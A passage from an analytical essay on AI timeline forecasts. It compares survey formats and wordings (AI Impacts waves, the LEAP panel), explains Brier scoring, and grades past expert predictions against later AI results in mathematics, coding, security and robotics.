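
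In the 2023 data, about 85% of the people who named a year thought that full automation of the retail salesperson's job would be at least as likely as not by 2043. Only about half of those who gave a probability for 2043 thought so.

The combined HLMI wait of 24 years is about 1.4 times the shorter format's wait, and the longer format's wait is about 1.4 times the combined one. If the payment site and the fine-tune followed the same pattern, a task with a combined wait of five years would have a wait of 3.5 years in one format and seven in the other, so its date would be 2027 or 2030 instead of 2028. The Swift song might not follow this pattern, given what happened in 2016.

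### Every task or every occupation

The wording of the milestone can matter even more than the format. In all three waves, the 50% date for FAOL was more than 60 years later than the one for HLMI, although machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues mention several differences between the two questions that could help explain the gap.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. That assumption can't explain much of the gap on its own. The original method gives an 80% chance of HLMI by 2110 and a 50% chance of FAOL. If the assumption were the only difference, respondents would have to believe there was at least a 38% chance of a disruption severe enough to delay full automation past 2110 (0.80 × 0.62 ≈ 0.50).

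The questions that came first are a more likely explanation for the gap. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and give a date for it. FAOL can't arrive until the last occupation is automatable, so this exercise probably pushed the answers later. Respondents to the HLMI question had no such prompt, and many may have pictured typical tasks instead of the hardest ones. If so, the FAOL date was more carefully considered.

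Some respondents may also have seen a real difference in meaning, since a machine could do each part of a teacher's job separately and still be unable to run a classroom for a year. But running a classroom is itself a task, and HLMI covers every task, which weakens this explanation.

Finally, respondents may have thought about adoption, even though both definitions tell them to "Think feasibility, not adoption." The phrase "full automation of labor" suggests a world in which nobody works, which would also depend on laws, wages and what customers want. Researchers could test this explanation by asking the same people for both a feasibility date and an adoption date. The explanation would look strong if the adoption dates were close to the usual FAOL dates and the feasibility dates were much earlier.

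The survey's definition of HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, instead describes HLMI as AI that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human." That would be a much easier milestone than automating every occupation, so careless summaries like this one can make the gap look less puzzling than it is.

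Respondents react less strongly to some changes in a definition. Zhang and colleagues asked when machines will be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker, which is an easier standard than HLMI. The 50% date was 2060, compared with 2058 for HLMI when they reanalyzed the 2016 data in the same way. They also asked the 2016 respondents again using the original definition. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, though in such a small group that change could be chance.

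Grace and colleagues got another date from a third kind of question, which asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If an area covered 40% of the distance in 10 years, it would need another 15 years at the same speed. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the HLMI wait of 24 years and far from the FAOL wait of 93.

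Adamczewski notes that, with effects this large, a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. He still prefers to combine the answers, because people who need a forecast can't do much with several incompatible answers. Combining them is reasonable for a summary, but a combined date of 2073 doesn't mean that researchers have a settled view about the 2070s.

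### Whether concrete questions are more stable

A payment site is easier to picture than the automation of all labor, so its forecast date ought to depend less on the wording. Nobody has tested this properly. The survey described human-level AI in two ways but gave each of its 39 tasks only one description, so the task forecasts may look stable only because nobody has varied the wording.

The payment site would be a good first task for testing the effect of wording, because respondents to the actual survey could have pictured either a shop that connects to an existing payment provider or a site that processes payments itself. Half of the respondents in a new survey could read the first description and half the second. If the two waits differed by a factor of two or more, the published date would reflect how people read the question as much as what they expect of AI.

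An analyst could test the effect of the format without a new survey, because the 2023 responses are public and include roughly 125 answers per task in each format. The analyst could divide the fixed-years wait by the fixed-probabilities wait for every task and compare the results with the ratio of two for HLMI. Ratios are fairer than differences in years, because two forecasts for a task that is five years away are unlikely to differ by 17 years. A typical ratio near one would show that the format affects answers to concrete questions less, while a ratio near two would show that their dates vary less only because the events are closer.

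The evidence so far is mixed. For image classification, a very concrete task, the two question formats in the 2016 survey wave produced forecasts of 4.5 and 10 years, a ratio of about 2.2. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the most general milestone, the ratio was only 1.25 at the 10% level.

For concrete tasks, Zhang and colleagues changed the question from when a task would be feasible to when someone would have achieved it and made the result public, so that later observers could check. This should have made the dates later, but 13 of the 18 tasks that also appeared in the 2016 survey got earlier ones. The 50% date for a *New York Times* bestseller, for example, moved from 2059 to 2034. Three years of progress may have outweighed the stricter wording.

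Chance may have contributed too, since each task drew only about 36 forecasts. Under the same assumption that gave a margin of error of about four percentage points for a task in the 2023 wave, the margin here would be about 11 points. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant correlation between people's dates for the tasks and their dates for human-level AI. With so little data, the study could have missed a moderate correlation, but the result doesn't support the idea that someone's forecast for a concrete task shows what they expect of AI in general.

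### How forecasters are chosen and rewarded

AI Impacts chooses respondents based on their publications, whether or not they are interested in forecasting, and its $50 payment doesn't depend on accuracy. It tests its questions beforehand by having people think aloud while they answer.

Superforecasters earn the title through accuracy. Most ranked in the top 2% in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest did very well on the public site Good Judgment Open. Their advantage on geopolitical questions lasted for several years, but they may know much less about AI than the researchers do. On the prediction site Metaculus, anyone can make a forecast and revise it later. People there answer the questions that interest them, so those who answer a given question may not be typical of any larger group.

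The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to several groups. For its 2022 tournament, it recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who deliberated in four stages over four months (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Its current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025 and surveys its members monthly. The panel includes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organizations, chosen as the kind of people policymakers would consult (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer too. The experts wrote explanations for their forecasts and spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, about three times as long as the 2023 AI Impacts survey took.

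Paying for accuracy gives people a reason to think harder. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel* offers panelists $200 for each six months of work and another $300 if they are among the most accurate. But this works only if the outcomes are known soon enough. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, solved this problem by asking about benchmark scores and other markers that they could check at the end of the year. A forecast about 2050 is much harder to reward, and a feasibility date is harder still, because nobody can observe feasibility directly.

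### What the groups expect

Everyone in LEAP answers the same question, so differences between the groups come from the people, not the wording. The table shows results from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026. The first two rows are medians, and the others are averages among people who answered in both years. The impact scale runs up to 10, where 7 is a "technology of the decade," such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century," such as electricity.

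| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task AI does 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year AI does eight-hour tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI's impact by 2040, as forecast in mid-2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| AI's impact by 2040, as forecast in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

The first two rows don't fit together well. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes about 1.2 doublings, or about nine months at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months. At that pace, experts who expected 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 should have expected eight hours during 2027. They may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may have answered differently because one question asked for a length and the other for a year.

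In the first LEAP surveys, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts usually expected faster progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found the same pattern in the fourth survey. By spring 2026, however, superforecasters gave an earlier date than experts for eight-hour tasks. The public expected slower progress than the experts on most questions. As groups, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts.

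Individual experts disagreed far more than these groups did. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between people and 49% to each person's own uncertainty. A quarter of the experts expected most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, while another quarter expected less than 10%. A journalist who interviews three experts could therefore get very different answers depending on which three they choose, even if all the experts have the same job.

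The panel's best-known date is 2050, the median expert forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The results define AGI as AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. A footnote to the same results instead defines it as AI that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

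The date is also conditional, which summaries tend to omit. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. They then gave a year, assuming this happens. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Without the assumption, the experts' chance by 2050 is only about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are rough, because multiplying the medians of two questions doesn't give exactly the typical expert's view.

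The survey's HLMI date of 2047 is earlier than the panel's AGI date, even though HLMI should take longer because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. This doesn't show that AI researchers are more optimistic than LEAP's experts, because the questions had different formats, the panel's date depends on when a majority will agree, and the surveys took place two and a half years apart.

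A newer wave of the AI Impacts survey would at least reduce the difference in time, but the results of the 2024 wave don't appear to be out. Katja Grace wrote in July 2025 that they "should be out soon," in reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), but the group's blog listed none as of January 2026. The 2023 wave is therefore still the latest source for the dates of the three milestone tasks.

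### The dispute over three scenarios

LEAP's first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The November 10, 2025 paper reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario and a 28% chance for the slow one. Four days later, Bouchard (2025) objected to the question's design in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*.

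Bouchard's first complaint was that even the slow scenario contains a lot of progress. In it, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and it makes three-minute songs that listeners who don't know the source judge to be as good as a major label's releases. Someone who expected much less had no option that fit, and the label "slow" may have led people to regard such progress as the minimum. Connacher Murphy, one of the paper's authors, replied that respondents only had to pick the closest match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. He added that some panelists thought the scenario had already come true.

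The second, more serious complaint was that the survey had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, rather than how probable each scenario was. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress and expects the whole panel to recognize it if it happens. The average share that this expert expects to choose "rapid" is 25%, but the most likely share is 0%, so the expert could give either answer. Another expert, who is sure that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid anyway, would also answer 25%. Nobody can recover the experts' probabilities from these answers, and some respondents probably misread the question.

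By December 2 the institute had changed the text so that it no longer presents the 23% figure as a probability. It now says that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the world is closest to the rapid scenario.

The institute asked in this way because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but they can count the panel's votes, so the institute can score the forecasts and reward accurate ones. Its later AGI question keeps this advantage and avoids the confusion by asking for the probability that a majority of the panel will agree. For the scenarios, the institute could have asked experts for their own probabilities as well as the expected votes. It could have scored only the vote forecasts, but readers would also have known what the experts believed.

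Bouchard also pointed to an earlier survey by the institute on the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered in percent, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X," with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Murphy replied that measuring very small probabilities is a separate problem. That is probably right, and nothing suggests that the dates for the milestone tasks depend nearly as much on the answer format. But a reader who saw only one of the institute's two medians could not have known how much the format had affected it.

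## How the forecasts turned out

For 15 of the 32 tasks in the 2016 wave, the typical respondent thought AI would have an even chance of success in exactly ten years. Those ten years ended in mid-2026, so those forecasts can now be checked. When people first graded the forecasts in 2023, the 2016 ones looked remarkably good and the 2022 ones already looked poor. Since then, AI has done some of the hardest tasks decades earlier than forecast, while some supposedly easier ones remain undone.

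### The Brier score

A single outcome can't show whether a 30% forecast was right or wrong. The Brier score gets around this by averaging over many forecasts:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

Suppose someone gives three tasks chances of 90%, 50% and 10%, and AI does the first two. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.01, so the score, which is their average, is 0.09. If AI had done the last two instead, the errors would be 0.81, 0.25 and 0.81, and the score would be 0.62. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

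A forecaster can get a fairly low score without being able to tell one task from another. If AI does 30% of the tasks on a list, a person who gave every task a 30% chance scores 0.21.

### The 2016 forecasts as of February 2023

Patrick Levermore scored the forecasts from the 2016 wave for the research group Rethink Priorities. He counted only public achievements, allowed a year's lag, and used the respondents' probabilities for five and a half years after the survey. He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15, compared with about nine implied by the forecasts.

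The table shows his scores, after he had corrected two of his verdicts.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The respondents' actual dates | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| Every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.26 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| The same forecasts shuffled among the tasks (one shuffle) | 0.31 |
| Random choice among 10%, 50% and 90% | 0.36 |

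Levermore concluded that the experts had done fairly well and that people should be a little more skeptical of forecasts far earlier or later than theirs. He warned that he had written the post quickly and that some verdicts were subjective.

The experts got the overall pace about right, but they showed little knowledge of which tasks would come first. They expected AI to do about 28% of the tasks. Giving every task a 28% chance would have scored 0.216, close to the experts' unrounded score of 0.2125.

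Levermore thought his method was unfair to the experts because it rounded their probabilities down. For example, if they gave a task a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten, he counted it as 10%. But the rounding doesn't seem to have hurt their score much. Linear interpolation between each task's answers to estimate the probability at five and a half years also gives a score of 0.216.

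Shifting the dates may also increase the error by less than he reported. Applying his rounding rule to the dates and verdicts in his published table reproduces the 0.21 but gives 0.24 when the waits are multiplied by 1.5 and 0.25 when they are divided by 1.5. Differences of this size can depend on a single verdict. If a judge changes the verdict on a task with a 10% forecast from "not done" to "done," the task's squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.81, which adds 0.025 to the average over 32 tasks.

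### Disputed verdicts

Careful judges disagreed about some of the verdicts. Scott Alexander was grading the same forecasts for Asterisk, and his questions led Levermore to change his mind about StarCraft II and explaining a computer's moves in a game.

The StarCraft task is to beat the best human players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen." In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players. It also won two games out of three against the Finnish champion Serral, but he played under heavy restrictions. Levermore first counted this as a success, then decided that "the best" meant the very best and reversed his verdict. The reversal didn't affect the score, because the forecast was 50%. AlphaStar also received data directly from the game instead of watching the screen. But DeepMind had limited how fast it could act, and a lab that removed the limit might well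 have met the survey's standard of feasibility.

**Sorting code.** One task is to write readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard sorting method, when "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work. OpenAI's Codex could write such code by 2021, but it had trained on public programs that included quicksort. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts thought this disqualified it. Levermore replied that "given" refers to what the system receives with the request, since otherwise the question would have said "trained only on." The wording supports Levermore's reading, but the task was apparently meant to test whether a machine could work out an algorithm from examples, which supports Stein-Perlman's.

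The school essay task requires a system to write a history essay that would earn high grades in high school and pass plagiarism detectors. In February 2023 Levermore could find no such essay, so he did not count the task as done. One teacher had given two of ChatGPT's attempts 9 out of 20 or less. Levermore's decision surprised Alexander, who listed the task as done in 2023. Levermore later agreed that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in February 2023, was good enough. If he had counted the task, the total would have been 11 tasks and the experts' score would have been 0.24.

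Whether the essay forecast counts as accurate also depends on the grading method. The 2016 respondents gave 2023 as their 50% date, so Alexander counted the forecast as exactly right. Under Levermore's rules, it would have made their score worse, because their rounded forecast for early 2022 was only 10%.

The other correction, on explaining a computer's moves, raised the experts' score from 0.19 to 0.21. Levermore accepted this task partly because ChatGPT had explained its own moves in Scrabble. He had also asked it to imagine watching DeepMind's Agent57 play an Atari game and to describe what the program was doing, but this is weak evidence because the game never took place.

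### The 2016 and 2022 waves compared

In Asterisk, Alexander called the accuracy of the 2016 wave "mind-boggling." By his count, six tasks had come earlier than the respondents' 50% dates and six later. Only three of their 90% dates had passed by then, and Angry Birds was the only task that missed its date.

The 2022 wave asked the same questions of researchers from the same two conferences, but only 45 of the respondents had also taken part in 2016. This time, AI did nine tasks earlier than expected and none later. For eight of the nine, respondents had given AI less than a 10% chance of succeeding so soon.

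The count of nine to zero makes the forecasts look worse than they were. The earliest 50% date in the 2022 wave was 2024, so no task could have been overdue when Alexander checked in 2023. The forecasts for tasks that AI had already done are harder to excuse. Besides poker, these included grouping unfamiliar images and writing simple sorting code, which respondents expected in 2025, four years after AI had done both.

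Respondents also barely ranked the tasks, which helps explain why their expected order correlated only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual one. The median forecast was exactly five years for 16 of the 32 tasks, including poker, laundry folding, Lego assembly and the Putnam mathematics contest.

(Alexander's two tables don't quite agree. The one for 2016 lists 11 tasks as done, and the one for 2022 lists nine, leaving out speech transcription and making video of a scene from a new angle.)

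### Whether respondents give a standard distance

Alexander suggests that respondents don't work out a date. They choose a wait that sounds right for something "hard, but not impossible," and would choose the same wait in any year. If so, the 2016 respondents were lucky, because their standard waits happened to end around the time of ChatGPT. The 2022 respondents chose similar waits and were badly wrong.

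If respondents had placed each task the same number of years away in 2022 as in 2016, their forecast dates would have moved six years later. The median shift was three years later. The average shift was only about one year later because the forecasts for three tasks moved much earlier: publishable theorems by 29 years, the Putnam contest by 24 and a bestselling novel by 14. Alexander concludes that respondents were about halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away.

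The waits suggest a different version of his idea, in which respondents do seem to rely on round numbers but had switched to a smaller one by 2022. The most common median wait was ten years in 2016, for 15 tasks, and five years in 2022, for 16 tasks.

The 2023 wave, which came about 14 months after the 2022 wave, is a further test of whether forecasts stay a fixed distance away. Grace and colleagues found that the predicted dates moved one year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. If the distance were fixed, the dates would have moved a little over a year later. The release of ChatGPT between the two waves evidently influenced respondents.

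Several other explanations could account for part of the 2022 failure:

- Respondents may not have known what AI could already do. This fits the poker forecast, but it can't fully explain the five tasks that Alexander's judges credited to ChatGPT, which didn't exist yet.
- They may have assumed that the survey wouldn't ask about tasks AI had already done. A few people did answer zero. Again, this can't explain the ChatGPT tasks, for which respondents gave waits as long as those for other hard problems.
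- They may have read the conditions more strictly than the judges did, as Stein-Perlman did with the sorting code. This is less plausible for poker, where all three judges agreed.
- The timing of one product may have decided the result. The forecast waits for the five ChatGPT tasks were four, five, five, nine and ten years. If OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in 2027, three of the five forecasts would have looked excellent.

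The last explanation applies to both waves, because the five ChatGPT tasks are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. The best overall explanation is probably that respondents chose round numbers, lowered them when something impressive happened, and knew little about tasks outside their own specialties.

The forecasts from the 2016 wave have had mixed results. By 2023, AI had done six of the 15 tasks forecast to take ten years, and it has probably done at least one more since, reading text aloud as well as a voice actor. That is close to the half that a well-calibrated forecaster would expect. The worst errors were on tasks forecast to take much longer.

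### Mathematics

Grace (2017) listed the four tasks that the first wave's respondents didn't expect AI to do within ten years under either question format. Two were mathematical: doing well in the Putnam contest, and finding and proving publishable theorems.

The Putnam is an annual contest for North American undergraduates with 12 problems worth 120 points, and the typical score is close to zero. The task in the survey is to perform as well as the best human entrants. The 2016 respondents gave this a 10% chance by 2031 and 50% by 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 on the 2024 problems, compared with 90 for the best human. The problems had been public for almost a year and DeepSeek arranged the grading, so this wasn't quite the same as entering the contest. But AI systems have since earned perfect scores at the 2026 International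 Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems were new, so the Putnam task is almost certainly feasible.

Respondents expected the task of solving a long-unsolved problem, which the survey added in 2023, to be much harder. The system receives a list of famous open problems, "such as the Millennium Prize problems," and has to solve one without further human input. Respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2050, a later date than for any other task on the survey's list.

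In 2026 AI settled several problems of this kind:

- In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.
- By July someone had used Anthropic's model Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns functions built from polynomials. It holds that if a certain determinant, which measures how the function stretches space near each point, is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial function can undo it. To check a counterexample, one computes the determinant and shows that two different inputs give the same output. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture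 counterexample*, notes that this is very quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.
- In November AI contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the Millennium Prize problems.
- On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The question is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. The paper constructs an operator that doesn't.

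The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous of the four, but a proof found with AI may have involved human help. The invariant subspace problem is a better match for the survey's wording. The Spanish blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reports, in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), that an internal model found the argument and that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. A formal version also passed computer proof checkers. The survey's definition allows checking a finished proof but not giving the model a hint along the way. Only a full record of the model's work could rule out such a hint, but the task is almost certainly feasible as the survey defined it, about 24 years earlier than forecast.

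Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel (LEAP) were also too cautious. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The question allows human involvement, so the Riemann hypothesis would count.

The task of publishing theorems is harder to judge, although it was forecast for 2045, five years before the unsolved problem. The system must prove theorems "routinely and autonomously," and it must also think of them. AI now contributes to publishable results. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI," as Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in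 my kitchen*. But people verified and simplified the result, and people had already posed the problem, as they have with every famous open problem.

### The 2023 forecasts in December 2026

The order of tasks in the survey's chart narrows down some dates that the paper doesn't state. AI Impacts puts the bestselling novel at about 2030. The chart by Grace and colleagues places laundry folding shortly before the novel, and the Putnam contest and the security flaw after it but within ten years of the survey.

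The security task is to find and patch a flaw in an open-source project with more than 100,000 users. DARPA, the US defense research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, whose final took place in August 2025. The competing systems worked without human help. Besides flaws that the organizers had planted, they found 18 real ones in widely used software and produced 11 patches for real flaws.

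Folding laundry, by contrast, has taken longer than first forecast. The survey's milestone is to fold clothes as well and as fast as the typical clothing store employee. Respondents in 2016 expected this by about 2022, and those in 2022 expected it by 2027. In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that emptied a dryer and folded the contents, but it was much slower than a person. There appears to be no public demonstration of a robot folding as fast as store staff.

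| Task | 50% date | State in December 2026 | Source | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment site | 2028 or earlier | Done with test payments | Tran and colleagues; Liang and Ho | Security |
| Fine-tune a language model | 2028 or earlier | Done | Rank and colleagues | Low bar for success |
| Song by a known artist | 2028 or earlier | Not shown | None | Few open attempts |
| Fold laundry | About 2030 or earlier | Done, but slowly | Physical Intelligence | Speed |
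| Putnam contest | 2030 to 2033 | Almost certainly feasible | DeepSeek | Problems already public |
| Find and patch a security flaw | 2030 to 2033 | Done | DARPA | Number of users |
| Wire a new house | 2040 | Not shown | None | None |
| Machine-learning study and paper | 2042 | Two failed attempts | Kirgis and colleagues | Very small sample |
| Publishable theorems | 2045 | Partly done | Aaronson | People choose the questions |
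| Long-unsolved problem | 2050 | Done | *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* | Possible hints |

If progress was faster or slower than expected and multiplying every predicted wait by the same number would correct the forecasts, the error is one of speed. If no such number exists, there is an error of order. Respondents in the 2023 wave made both kinds of error. AI did, or almost certainly could have done, five of the table's ten tasks before their 50% dates, and none of the ten is overdue yet, so respondents generally expected slower progress than occurred.

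But underestimating the speed of progress can't be the whole problem. The long-unsolved problem was forecast to take 27 years to solve and took about three, or about one-ninth as long. If the other tasks had also taken one-ninth of their forecast time, robots would have been folding laundry at full speed by 2024 and wiring houses by 2025, and AI would have been writing publishable machine-learning papers by the end of 2025.

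Levermore had noticed a similar pattern in the 2016 forecasts. AI had advanced faster than expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. Some of the delay in games may reflect a lack of interest, as with Angry Birds, but companies have strong reasons to build robots that do housework and wiring. The more likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and a computer can't easily check household wiring or the value of a research paper.

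### Forecasts for the next year or so

Forecasters have done better at predicting benchmark scores only a year ahead. At the end of 2024, the publication AI Digest asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI helped analyze the results. The 421 participants were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The table shows their median forecasts for five benchmarks. The starting scores include results from o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was being prepared or answered.

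| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

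The forecasts about AI's effects on the world were less accurate. Participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old. But even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth that many participants assumed would have produced at most $19 billion. Participants overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

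They also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings in several areas. OpenAI raised its ratings for cybersecurity (forecast at 60%), model autonomy (65%) and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (30%). The Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, although three questions are too few to show much about accuracy.

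The well-known scenario *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of AI progress in 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions for that year was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, a year's worth of predicted progress takes about 18 months. The group has since helped AI Digest run another survey, which will be ready to score within weeks and is described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

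LEAP's experts underestimated how quickly scores would rise on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In a survey that ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, almost five years ahead of that forecast. In a September 2025 paper, the institute had also found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

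The jump in ability may have been smaller than the jump in scores. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems, or 20% of the set. A model that could solve such problems 14% of the time on average would get at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one of several models would do so is higher. This doesn't excuse the forecast, because the question was about the best score any model would achieve, and forecasters should have allowed for a lucky one.
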